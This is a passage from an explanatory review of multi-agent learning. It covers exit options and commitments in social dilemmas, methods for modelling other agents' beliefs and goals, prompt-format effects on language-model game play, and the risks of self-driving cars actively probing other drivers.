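With ε at 0.01, an agent would keep to a policy even if it expected that policy to earn only 2% of the maximum. Leike and Hutter constructed their prior to produce this behaviour. Their result shows that such priors exist, but not that a sensible designer would end up with one. Still, it means that even unlimited computing power can't make up for a bad enough prior.

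A similar world-model protects Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent from real disasters, but it can also keep the agent away from a harmless first meeting unless the mentor steps in.

### Cooperation that never starts

So far the other agents have been cooperative or exploitative from the outset. If they choose their behaviour in response to what pays, the possibility of leaving affects how many of them cooperate. The optional prisoner's dilemma adds a third action, exit, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, use these payoffs for the player on the left, where σ is a number between 0 and 1:

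| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 | σ |
| Defect | 2 | 0 | σ |
| Exit | σ | σ | σ |

If either player exits, both receive σ. Exit is thus an outside option that beats mutual defection but not mutual cooperation.

In 2002, Christoph Hauert and colleagues studied players of this kind in games where a whole group shares a common fund, and called those who opt out loners. Loners can sustain cooperation by starting a cycle. A defector among cooperators earns 2 while they earn 1, so others copy it and defection spreads. When nearly everyone defects and earns 0, a loner earns σ, so loners spread. When nearly everyone has opted out, a few cooperators who meet each other earn 1, which is more than σ, so cooperation spreads again.

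The strongest argument for letting agents stay away is that without an exit, defection can take over permanently, with everyone earning 0. A loner's alternative may therefore be 0 rather than the 1 that cooperators get, so counting the whole difference between σ and 1 as a loss is misleading. The drawback is that cooperation lasts for only part of the cycle, and everyone earns σ while loners dominate.

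Agents might do better by first promising to cooperate. In Song and Han's model, each player decides before the game whether to accept a joint commitment. If both accept, each loses a small amount of payoff and a non-binding commitment is in force. Each player then cooperates, defects or exits. A strategy specifies whether to accept, what to do with a commitment and what to do without one, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies. Song and Han calculated how often each strategy would prevail in a population of 100 players who tend to copy more successful players.

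The option to exit made players slightly more willing to accept commitments, but they then left instead of cooperating. Cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as a commitment had any cost, and how often players exited depended almost entirely on σ. The payoffs help to explain why. If a player expects the other to cooperate with probability p and otherwise to defect, cooperating yields 2p − 1 on average. That is better than leaving only if p is above (1 + σ)/2, which is 75% when σ is 0.5. A non-binding promise gives a player little reason to be that confident, because defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating whenever the other player stays in the game.

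Song and Han then added an outside institution that pays a reward to players who keep their commitment. It could follow either of two rules:

- **Strict rule.** The institution rewards only committed players who cooperate. With σ at 0.1, a reward of around 0.75 was enough to turn a population of mostly defectors into one of mostly cooperators. A higher exit payoff helped further, because it reduced the number of players who promised to cooperate and then defected.
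- **Flexible rule.** The institution rewards any committed player who doesn't defect. This also promoted cooperation, but some players learned to commit, collect the reward and leave. The higher the exit payoff, the more of them did so, at the expense of cooperators.

Although staying away undermined promises, the flexible rule could still leave the population better off overall when the payoff from exit was high and the budget for rewards was small. The model covers strangers who meet once and keep no record of each other. The results may not carry over to agents that meet repeatedly, because they have more reason to keep their word.

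Experiments can't measure what agents lose by staying away if the agents have to take part. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight language models play ten-round games in pairs, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a short message before each round. The prompt required each model to pick one of two actions and did not allow it to refuse to interact. With messages, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and average payoffs rose in all four games. The messages were non-binding, like the commitments in Song and Han's model, where many players used the exit. Whether messages would help language models as much if the models could leave is an open question.

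### Caution that others can count on

Staying away can also change how others behave. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day. The careful days bring fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys, so the experiment favours careful driving.

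Suppose a manufacturer sells many such cars and all of them drive carefully. Other drivers learn this and start to cut them off and deny them right of way. Journeys become much longer than the experiment predicted, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars in this way.

They model such situations as Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards may depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone predicts your choice and fills a box with money, or leaves it empty, before you choose. They offer a simple version of the puzzle as a sketch of the driving example. If p is the probability that the car drives assertively, the assertive action earns 10p on average and the timid action earns 5 + 10p:

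| Probability of driving assertively | Reward for assertive action | Reward for timid action | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, the timid action earns 5 more than the assertive one. But acting timidly destroys the reputation that the timid action benefits from. The average reward is 5 + 5p, so a car that is always assertive earns twice as much as one that is always timid.

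Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given the rewards that the policy itself brings about. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided it keeps exploring and its value estimates become accurate in the long run. In the driving example, the only ratifiable policy is to be timid every time, so the learner ends up with 5 instead of 10 even though its estimates are correct.

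Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly like this, because most things around a car respond to what the car does and not to its general policy. The numbers in the sketch are also invented, and they leave out the risk of a crash when another driver is assertive too, which is the main argument for caution.

*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* describes an experiment in which two learners started at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid and each had to reach the opposite edge. They received a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for colliding. In one layout they faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. Whichever learner found the reward first learned to go straight to its goal, while the other learned to step aside or wait. The researchers had expected the learners to share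 the burden of avoiding each other.

Once one learner yields and the other goes straight, neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose that going straight earns 10 points, giving way earns 8 and a crash loses 50. The yielding learner would need to be about 97% sure that the other would give way before going straight was worth the risk. By yielding, it gives up 2 points per crossing, far less than it would lose in a crash, and both learners reach their goals. Two agents that always gave way would do worse between them than one that yields and one that doesn't.

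Only the yielding learner loses out, though, and only because the other learner found the reward first. The aggressive learner didn't set out to intimidate it, as an extortionist would, but the yielding learner ends up in much the same position. If it stops exploring, the hot stove effect keeps it in its role, and it would go on giving way even to a partner that had since learned to stop for it. The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers repeated the training, so it is unclear how reliably these roles emerge.

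## How can an agent model others whose internal states it cannot see?

If a learner keeps giving way to a partner that has since learned to stop for it, the learner is acting on an outdated prediction. To do better, it has to infer from what it observes how the partner would act now. Methods for doing this differ in how much internal reasoning they attribute to the partner. The simplest model only how often the partner takes each action, while the most elaborate model it as a reasoner with goals and beliefs, including beliefs about the learner.

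| Method | Input | Output | Update | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action frequencies | The co-player's past actions | Probability of each next action | Add each new action to a count | The co-player will act as it has acted before |
| Types | Past actions and a list of types | Probability of each type | Bayes' rule | The list includes the true type or a similar one |
| Behaviour embeddings | Recent history of play | A few numbers that describe the co-player's behaviour | A trained neural network recalculates the numbers | New co-players resemble those met in training |
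| Inverse planning | Past actions, a model of the world and a list of goals | Probability of each goal | Bayes' rule, with probabilities from a planner | The co-player pursues its goal fairly efficiently |
| Recursive reasoning | The learner's own actions and observations, and a list of models of the co-player | Probability of each combination of world state and model | Bayes' rule, with a simulation of the co-player's own learning | The co-player is rational and reasons less deeply than the learner |

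### Counting past actions

In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, the learner counts how often the co-player has taken each action and uses the frequencies as its prediction. If a robot has backed off in 18 of 20 meetings, the learner expects it to back off next time with probability 0.9. The learner can also start with some imaginary observations, as the learners in the hot stove example did with their eight partners, so that one early result doesn't change the prediction too much.

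A learner that tracks only how often another agent takes each action cannot detect how its own behaviour affects that agent. Suppose a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma always copies the learner's previous move. If the learner cooperates in a random half of the rounds, it sees the partner cooperate half the time and concludes that its own choices make no difference. If it keeps separate counts for rounds after it cooperated and rounds after it defected, it sees the partner cooperate in 100% of the first group and 0% of the second.

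More detailed counts need more data. If the prediction depends on the last n observations and each can take m values, the learner needs up to mⁿ sets of counts. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so predicting from the last five rounds needs 4⁵ = 1,024 sets, most of which will stay empty for a long time. Albrecht and Stone describe several ways to deal with this. One program keeps many sets of counts, some more detailed than others, and uses whichever gives the most definite prediction in the current situation. A poker program starts by predicting what a perfectly rational opponent would do and gradually shifts its prediction towards the actions it observes.

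Even so, counting gives no information about situations that have never come up, such as Grim's response to a first defection.

### Choosing among types

A learner that already has a list of types doesn't have to discover a co-player's behaviour from scratch. Each type θ gives the probability of every action after every history, so the learner only has to find out which type fits. After seeing action a, it applies Bayes' rule:

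new P(θ) is proportional to old P(θ) × P(a | θ, history)

The types may come from an expert, from earlier co-players or from recorded games. If the true type is on the list, a few observations are often enough to identify it.

In the running example, suppose the learner stays out and watches its potential partner deal with third parties. Cooperative partners deal fairly 90% of the time and exploitative ones 40% of the time. Each fair dealing therefore multiplies the odds that the partner is cooperative by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The learner starts at q = 0.5, which means odds of 1:

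| Fair dealings seen | Odds that the partner is cooperative | q | Expected payoff of a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 0.84 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 11.39 | 0.92 | 2.44 |

After one fair dealing, q is just below the one-round threshold of 5/7 (about 0.71), and a second is enough to reach it. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, with β set to 0.95, would wait for a fourth fair dealing.

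An unfair dealing is stronger evidence than a fair one here. It multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. If the third dealing is unfair, q falls from 0.84 to 0.46, and the learner needs two more fair dealings before it should meet the partner.

The learner can watch a partner from a distance before deciding whether to avoid it or trust it. Suppose it watches two of the partner's dealings with others and meets the partner only if both are fair. It will meet 81% of cooperative partners and 16% of exploitative ones. If the two types are equally common, its average payoff is 1.41, compared with 1 for avoiding every partner and −0.5 for meeting every partner. This calculation ignores the time spent watching and assumes that the partner treats others as it would treat the learner.

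Albrecht and Stone explain that many systems for judging trust combine an agent's own experience with reports from others and its knowledge of a partner's role. The agent then uses the result to decide whom to deal with at all.

The method's main weakness appears when the partner's true type is missing from the list. Suppose the partner deals fairly 65% of the time, exactly halfway between the two types. Each fair dealing raises the log odds by 0.81 and each unfair one lowers them by 1.79, so these balance only if about 69% of dealings are fair. The learner will therefore eventually become almost certain that this partner is exploitative. If the partner is fair 75% of the time, the learner will become almost certain of the opposite.

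The probabilities don't reveal the mistake in either case, because Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with one another. The learner could find the mistake by separately checking how often the partner deals fairly. If it is sure that the partner is exploitative, it should see fair dealings 40% of the time, but it sees them 65% of the time. Using a type that is close to the true one may do little harm, however. Samuel Barrett and colleagues found in 2011 that, in a game where agents chase prey across a grid, a type-based planner could perform well without the true types if it had similar ones.

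### Learned embeddings of behaviour

An agent can handle a partner that falls between types by replacing the list of types with a continuous scale. Albrecht and Stone describe a 2007 system in which a neural network, a program that learns its settings from examples, takes a co-player's actions as input and outputs a weight for each known type. Such a network could give the partner that is fair 65% of the time equal weights for "cooperative" and "exploitative".

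An embedding goes further and does without named types. It is a short list of numbers that summarises how a co-player behaves, and a common way to learn one has three steps:

1. One network, the encoder, turns a stretch of the co-player's behaviour into the numbers.
2. A second network, the decoder, uses the numbers to predict the co-player's next actions. Training adjusts both networks to make these predictions more accurate.
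3. The learner's own policy takes the numbers as an extra input, so that it can respond differently to different co-players.

The encoder should give similar embeddings, or lists of numbers, to co-players that behave alike, so experience with one helps the learner deal with another. Once trained, the learner can adjust to a new co-player within a game by running the encoder on its latest observations, with no further training. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such system, GSCU, which learns its embeddings before play begins and trains a single policy to respond to all of them.

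A person usually cannot interpret the numbers, so it is hard to tell what the learner has concluded about a co-player. The encoder also produces numbers for co-players unlike any in its training data, and these may be misleading. A type-based learner has the same problem with unfamiliar co-players, but its designers can read its list of types and see what is missing.

### Inferring goals from actions

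Suppose robot B comes through the doorway with two possible destinations, a charging station and a loading bay, each ten steps away. After three steps, B is seven steps from the charging station and nine from the loading bay. The charging station is the likelier goal, because B has wasted no steps if it is going there, whereas a trip to the loading bay would take twelve steps instead of ten.

This kind of reasoning is called inverse planning because it runs a planner backwards. An ordinary planner starts from a goal and finds actions, while the learner starts from actions and asks which goal would have led to them. It assumes that a co-player is less likely to take a route the more that route costs. A common formula is:

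P(goal | actions) is proportional to P(goal) × exp(−λ × extra cost)

λ is how efficient the learner assumes the co-player is. If the two destinations start out equally likely, the probability that the co-player is heading for the charging station rises to 88% when λ is 1, but only to 73% when λ is 0.5.

Albrecht and Stone trace the method to two lines of work. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner used planning software to compare the optimal plan for each goal with the optimal plan that includes the observed actions. Chris Baker and colleagues developed a very similar idea for worlds where actions have uncertain results.

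If someone blocks the corridor to the charging station, a learner that knows B's goal expects B to take the next shortest route, while a learner with only counts of B's past actions has no basis for predicting what B will do. B's next action may be less certain than its goal, because there are often several good ways to reach that goal.

The method can go wrong if the co-player has false beliefs. A robot with an outdated map may walk towards the loading bay because it thinks the charging station is there. Later versions by both groups infer beliefs as well as goals, but each action then has more possible explanations, so the learner may need to see more actions. The meaning of an action can also depend on whether the agents' goals conflict. For example, a robot that steps aside may be helping the learner or setting up an ambush.

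Most methods for recognising goals and plans also assume that the observed agent doesn't know anyone is watching. The learner's inference from fair dealings depended on the same assumption.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An exploitative partner that knows it is being watched may behave well until the learner approaches. Suppose half of all exploitative partners do this, dealing fairly 90% of the time while the learner watches, as cooperative partners do. The learner cannot tell these two groups apart by watching. If it starts at q = 0.5, a long record of dealings that are 90% fair rules out the other exploitative partners, but q then rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. This is below the threshold of 5/7, so the learner should stay out however long it has watched. A learner that ignored the possibility of pretence would become almost certain that the partner was cooperative.

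To allow for such partners, the learner needs a model of what the partner believes about the learner. The best-known framework for this is the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the one-agent case of the partially observable stochastic game. The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), the agent keeps a probability for each combination of a world state s and a model mⱼ of the co-player:

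b(s, mⱼ)

A learner's model of a co-player may be simple, such as a fixed set of action frequencies. It may also be what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call intentional, a model in which the co-player has beliefs and preferences and chooses rationally. Those beliefs can include beliefs about the learner.

The framework makes the hidden internal state precise through two assumptions. No agent can observe another's model directly, and no agent can change another's model except through what the other observes. After the learner acts and receives an observation oᵢ, it updates its belief as follows:

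1. For each model mⱼ, it works out the probability of each action aⱼ that the co-player might have taken.
2. It calculates how likely its own action and aⱼ together were to lead from state s to each new state s′.
3. It considers each observation oⱼ that the co-player might have received, and works out how the co-player would have revised its own beliefs. This turns the old model mⱼ into a new model m′ⱼ.
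4. It weights each possibility by the probability of its own observation oᵢ, adds up the possibilities that end in the same combination of s′ and m′ⱼ, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.

In symbols, with a for the two agents' actions together:

b′(s′, m′ⱼ) is proportional to the sum, over s, mⱼ, aⱼ and oⱼ, of
b(s, mⱼ) × P(aⱼ | mⱼ) × T(s, a, s′) × Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) × Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) × τ(mⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, m′ⱼ)

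T is the probability of the new state, and Oᵢ and Oⱼ are the probabilities of the two agents' observations. The last term, τ, is 1 if action aⱼ and observation oⱼ would turn mⱼ into m′ⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other. It can also give up 1 point to listen for growls, which it hears from the tiger's door 85% of the time. A second agent faces the same doors, and whenever either agent opens one, the game again places the tiger behind a random door. Each agent can also hear, imperfectly, whether the other has opened a door.

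Suppose that neither agent knows where the tiger is, both listen, and the learner hears a growl on the left and no door opening. It now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The other agent would hear a growl on the left with probability 0.85 if the tiger is there and 0.15 if it isn't. The learner therefore believes with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.75, that the other agent also suspects the left door.

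Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this learner with one that treated the other agent as noise, assuming it opened each door 10% of the time and listened the other 80%. With one step to play, the two learners did equally well, because the other agent's next move no longer mattered. With three steps, the modelling learner did better. In one situation, it estimated a 97% or so chance that the other agent would keep listening, compared with 80% under the noise model, so it could rely more on the growls it had already heard.

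Modelling the other agent reduced the losses caused by its presence, but the learner still did worse than an agent playing alone. The test also favoured the learner, which knew the other agent's payoffs, hearing and planning method, and was unsure only of its beliefs.

### What each extra level costs

An agent can model another agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, and this nesting could continue forever, so practical versions of the approach stop at a fixed level. A level-0 agent treats all other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the others. A level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on.

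Suppose a learner considers ten models at each level. At level 1, it has to solve about ten POMDPs to find out what each model would do. At level 2, each of the ten models is itself an agent with ten models, so the learner has to solve about 100. In general, M models at each level and l levels require solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. The time needed to solve each one can grow exponentially with its size, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited number of rounds.

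*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three reasons why modelling other agents' beliefs takes so much computation. The learner has to assign probabilities to combinations of world states and other agents' beliefs, and there may be infinitely many of these combinations. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Both problems get worse when the beliefs are nested, meaning that agents hold beliefs about each other's beliefs.

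*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the belief by a limited number of random samples at each level. This makes the belief more manageable but doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

A few levels of reasoning may be enough. Albrecht and Stone cite a 2004 study by Colin Camerer and colleagues, who fitted a model of this kind to many games between people and found an average depth of 1.5. In experiments with artificial agents playing repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors and negotiating, going deeper than two levels brought no significant benefit. However, a learner with a fixed depth can still be surprised by a co-player that reasons more deeply. Whether agents that model each other can ever predict each other correctly is a separate problem.

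### Separate beliefs for self and other

Some more recent models use active inference, a theory from neuroscience. An active-inference agent chooses actions with low expected free energy, a score that is lower for actions likely to produce outcomes the agent prefers or to give it useful information.

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built such an agent with separate representations of its own beliefs and the other agent's, so it can represent the other agent as mistaken or as unaware of something the first agent knows. To plan a move, it predicts what the other agent would do given that agent's beliefs and goals. It then evaluates its own options against each prediction, considers what both agents would observe next, and repeats the process for later moves.

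The researchers tested the agent in two tasks on a three-by-three grid:

- **Collision.** Two agents started in opposite corners and had to swap places. The shortest route for both ran through the centre, and if they tried to enter the same square, they were stuck for good. Two agents without theory of mind both headed for the centre and got stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it expected the other in the centre and took a longer way round, and both arrived. Nothing in its preferences told it to avoid collisions.
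- **Foraging.** Both agents knew of an apple in one corner, and other apples could appear elsewhere. Without theory of mind, both went for the known apple and only one got it. An agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other, explored a different square and found an apple there.

In both tasks, the agent used its model to keep out of the other agent's way. Because it could predict where the other agent would go, it had to avoid only one square.

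The tests were very small, however. They involved only two agents, and only one had theory of mind. That agent already knew the other's goal, which is usually one of the hardest things to find out. Pitliya and colleagues report no statistics over repeated runs and leave competitive tasks to future work. They also note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The comparison also can't show that representing beliefs helped, because the agents without theory of mind treated every move the other could make as equally likely. In the collision task, both agents could see each other's positions perfectly, so a simpler program that expected the other to take the shortest path would probably have done just as well.

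Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, apply active inference to repeated games with two or three players, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent keeps a separate belief about every other player's hidden type, which can lie anywhere between "cooperator" and "defector". This is like the running example, but with a sliding scale instead of two types. In practice, the type is just the player's tendency to choose each action, so the model represents less of the other players' minds than its vocabulary suggests and is closer to a refined way of counting actions.

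### Opponent models written in language

Agents built on large language models can describe a co-player's reasoning in words. Cao and colleagues observe that these agents usually explain and predict an opponent's behaviour in a single step, which makes it easy to miss important information or invent some. Their method, Structured Opponent Modeling (SOM), separates explanation from prediction.

The model of the opponent is a diagram with arrows from what the agent can observe, through possible intermediate thoughts, to the opponent's action. At first, the arrows run straight from observations to action. After each round, the language model writes a short explanation of why the opponent might have acted as it did. The system extracts the intermediate steps from these explanations, merges those that mean the same thing, and keeps the most frequent.

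The language model predicts the next action by working through the diagram one step at a time, starting from the observations. At each step it receives examples of past reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

Cao and colleagues tested the method mainly with GPT-4o, a model that newer ones had long since overtaken by 2026. In one game, players choose a number from 1 to 100 and try to come closest to 80% of the average. In another, they bid for water to stay alive. The best competing method was K-level reasoning, in which the language model reasons recursively about what others will think:

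| | SOM | K-level reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate in the number game | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Average rounds survived in the water auction | 7.8 | 7.1 |

K-level reasoning did better than SOM against some opponents. In the number game, it won 84% of games against agents that used the language model without any special method, while SOM won 80%. In the auction, it lasted longer than SOM against opponents that used SOM.

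The researchers then added the parts of the system one at a time. Without any diagram, the agent's predictions in the number game were off by 43% and it won 4% of games. The full system was off by 25.3% and won 61%. Adding the intermediate thoughts increased wins the most, from 19% to 51%, but reduced the prediction error only from 30.4% to 27.1%, so better prediction may not fully explain the extra wins. The finished model of an opponent also helped a much smaller language model, whose win rate against the same opponent rose from 7% to 31%.

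Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows in the diagrams represent patterns in observed behaviour, not verified causes, so the results don't show that the diagrams describe how opponents think. The system also saves every step of its reasoning whenever the final prediction is correct, so it can store a wrong explanation that happened to give the right answer. During evaluation, the diagram stayed fixed after five practice games, so the main results provide little evidence about opponents that change over a longer period.

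### When the prompt's format changes the behaviour

Results from games between language models may depend on details that seem irrelevant. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received a description of itself as a strategic agent that wanted to maximise its payoff. The researchers presented this description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, without changing its meaning.

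When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the rate of cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the prose. There were 30 runs for each format, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect of format also varied greatly between models:

| Model | Approximate gap in cooperation between formats (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
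| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 |

Changing how the players saw the history of the game mattered less, usually shifting cooperation by less than 10 percentage points. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test several formats and models before generalizing.

Their warning is about simulations of human society, but it applies equally to experiments on agent modelling. The main comparisons of SOM with other methods use one language model, and SOM's lead could be larger or smaller with another model or prompt. The same caution applies to Lorè and colleagues' finding that short messages stabilise play.

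When a learner's co-players are language models, each co-player's hidden internal state includes the prompt it received and that prompt's layout. Two copies of the same model may cooperate at very different rates because one received its instructions in prose and the other received the same instructions as a list. A learner that used inverse planning would probably infer that the two copies had different goals.

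## When is it worth the risk of interacting in order to learn about another agent?

A learner can discover some facts about a co-player only by interacting with it. Coop and Grim behave identically until someone defects, and exploitative partners that behave well under observation can keep a learner that only watches at q = 2/3. That is too low to justify interacting for a single round, but it may be high enough if the learner will face the same partner again, because the first interaction also provides information for later rounds.

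### The price of a first meeting

Suppose that the partner's type never changes, that one meeting reveals it, and that N rounds remain, counting this one. If the partner turns out to be cooperative, the learner goes on meeting it and earns 3N in total. If the partner is exploitative, the learner gets −4 now and stays out of the other N − 1 rounds, for a total of N − 5. Staying out throughout earns N. Meeting once and then choosing is therefore better if

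3Nq + (N − 5)(1 − q) > N

which simplifies to

q > 5/(2N + 5)

With one round left, the threshold is 5/7, as before. With two rounds left, it falls to 5/9, or about 0.56, so the watcher whose estimate is stuck at two thirds should now meet its partner. With ten rounds left, the threshold is only 0.2.

At q = 0.2, the first meeting yields −2.6 points on average, 3.6 less than staying out. But it also gives the learner a one-in-five chance of finding a partner worth 2 extra points in each of the nine later rounds. That adds 3.6 points on average, so the learner breaks even. Decision theorists call this 3.6-point gain the value of information, meaning how much better the learner expects to do because it will know more when it makes its later choices. Information that couldn't change any later choice has no such value, so a learner that had to stay out of the remaining nine rounds would gain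 nothing from knowing its partner's type.

### When a bad meeting does serious harm

Now let a bad first meeting cost L points instead of 4. The same steps give

q > (1 + L)/(L + 2N + 1)

With L = 100 and ten rounds left, the threshold is about 0.83, higher than the one-round threshold in the original game. Compared with staying out, a bad meeting loses 101 points, while a cooperative partner can add at most 2 points a round, or 20 in all, however informative the meeting is. Severe harm therefore makes avoidance the better choice again, unless very many rounds remain or exploitation is unlikely.

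Harm that also ends the learner's future raises the threshold further. Suppose that a learner that has been exploited earns nothing in any later round. It then loses the N − 1 points it would have earned by staying out, as well as the immediate damage, and the condition becomes q > (N + L)/(3N + L). The thresholds compare as follows:

| Rounds left | Bad meeting costs 4 | Costs 4 and ends later earnings | Costs 100 | Costs 100 and ends later earnings |
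|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A long enough future justifies a first meeting at almost any odds if the learner can recover from a bad one. If it can't recover, the threshold for meeting never falls below one third, because a longer future also gives it more to lose.

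A low-stakes first meeting can make interacting worth the risk when it otherwise wouldn't be. If the learner can arrange one at a tenth of the usual stakes, a bad outcome loses 10.1 points instead of 101, and with ten rounds left the threshold for interacting drops from 0.83 to 0.36. This works only if an exploitative partner would exploit the learner at the lower stakes instead of waiting for higher ones.

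### Cars that test other drivers

A driver who wants to change lanes often edges towards the next lane to see whether the car there makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a self-driving car the ability to plan such moves. They called this active information gathering, though later researchers usually call it active probing.

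The car keeps a probability b(φ) for each possible internal state φ of the other driver, here "attentive" or "distracted". It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ)

Entropy is about 0.69 when the two states are equally likely and zero when the car is certain. For each manoeuvre it might make, the car predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would respond, and how far each response would move its probabilities. It then looks for the manoeuvre with the highest expected value of

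(fall in entropy) + λ × (ordinary driving reward)

The driving reward includes avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much that reward counts relative to information. The car recalculates at every step, so it can abandon a probe halfway.

To predict drivers' responses, Sadigh and colleagues assumed that drivers choose the actions that suit them best. They estimated a typical driver's preferences from recordings in a driving simulator, and modelled a distracted driver as one who gives less weight to avoiding other cars. Their car could test a driver by nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of them, or inching into a junction.

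Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. In all three scenarios, the probing car identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only watched. At the junction, for example, the watching car waited and learned little, since attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike when nobody is in their way. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages show that the two groups drove differently, but they don't measure how much probing helped because they combine the results from both cars.

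The probing car needs a model of each kind of driver before it starts. *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) describes a more cautious robot that starts without knowing the other agents' policies. It estimates them from what the others do and takes only actions with a low estimated risk of a jointly dangerous situation, such as two Mars rovers in the same spot. If no action meets that standard, it takes the least risky one. The robot must see every agent's position and actions and know in advance which combinations are dangerous. It also assumes the others use common exploration strategies, so it too relies on a restricted class of models.

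A robot that only watches people can misjudge them, because its own behaviour limits what they do. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second behind a self-driving car travelling at 20. After 50 seconds, a car that only watched estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86, roughly its own speed. Another car alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, in which it chose the actions it expected to change its current beliefs most. It estimated 23.56.

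### Who bears the risk of a probe?

Braking in front of a driver to find out whether he is distracted is most dangerous when he is distracted. In Sadigh and colleagues' experiment, the car braked less for distracted drivers, and at the junction it backed up to let them through. But it had to begin the manoeuvre to get evidence of whether the driver was distracted. The drivers were also in a simulator, where a mistake couldn't injure anyone.

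The thresholds for a first meeting count only the learner's payoffs. A driver whom the learner cuts off shares the danger but doesn't benefit from the information. If the learner counted harm to its partner as its own, L and the threshold would both rise. Even a harmless probe can be unwelcome, and Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people would accept one. They also point out that a probe may change the state it is meant to measure, for example by making a defensive driver aggressive.

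The argument for probing anyway is that avoidance also has drawbacks on the road. Cars that treat other drivers as moving obstacles are physically safe but defensive and opaque, according to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a 2018 journal article on the same approach.

Later systems try to limit the danger while continuing to probe. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) cap the average loss across the worst few simulated outcomes (the conditional value at risk). A rare crash would barely affect an average over all outcomes. However, the designers set the cap, and the car's model of drivers generates the outcomes, so the cap doesn't protect a type of driver the model leaves out, such as one who panics.

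Chakravarty and colleagues' car also tries to influence the other driver to make safer choices. Wang, Lyu and Dolan's simulated car goes further by slowing down in front of a driver it has identified as fast, so that he will move to the other lane. A driver might reasonably object more to this than to the probe, even if it shortens his journey.

A car should also stop probing once there is little left to learn. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) simulates a car joining a motorway without knowing whether an approaching driver will yield. After 0.8 seconds the car speeds up to provoke a response, which makes its driving worse in the short term. When the other driver yields, the car becomes confident that the driver is cautious and can plan its merge on that basis.

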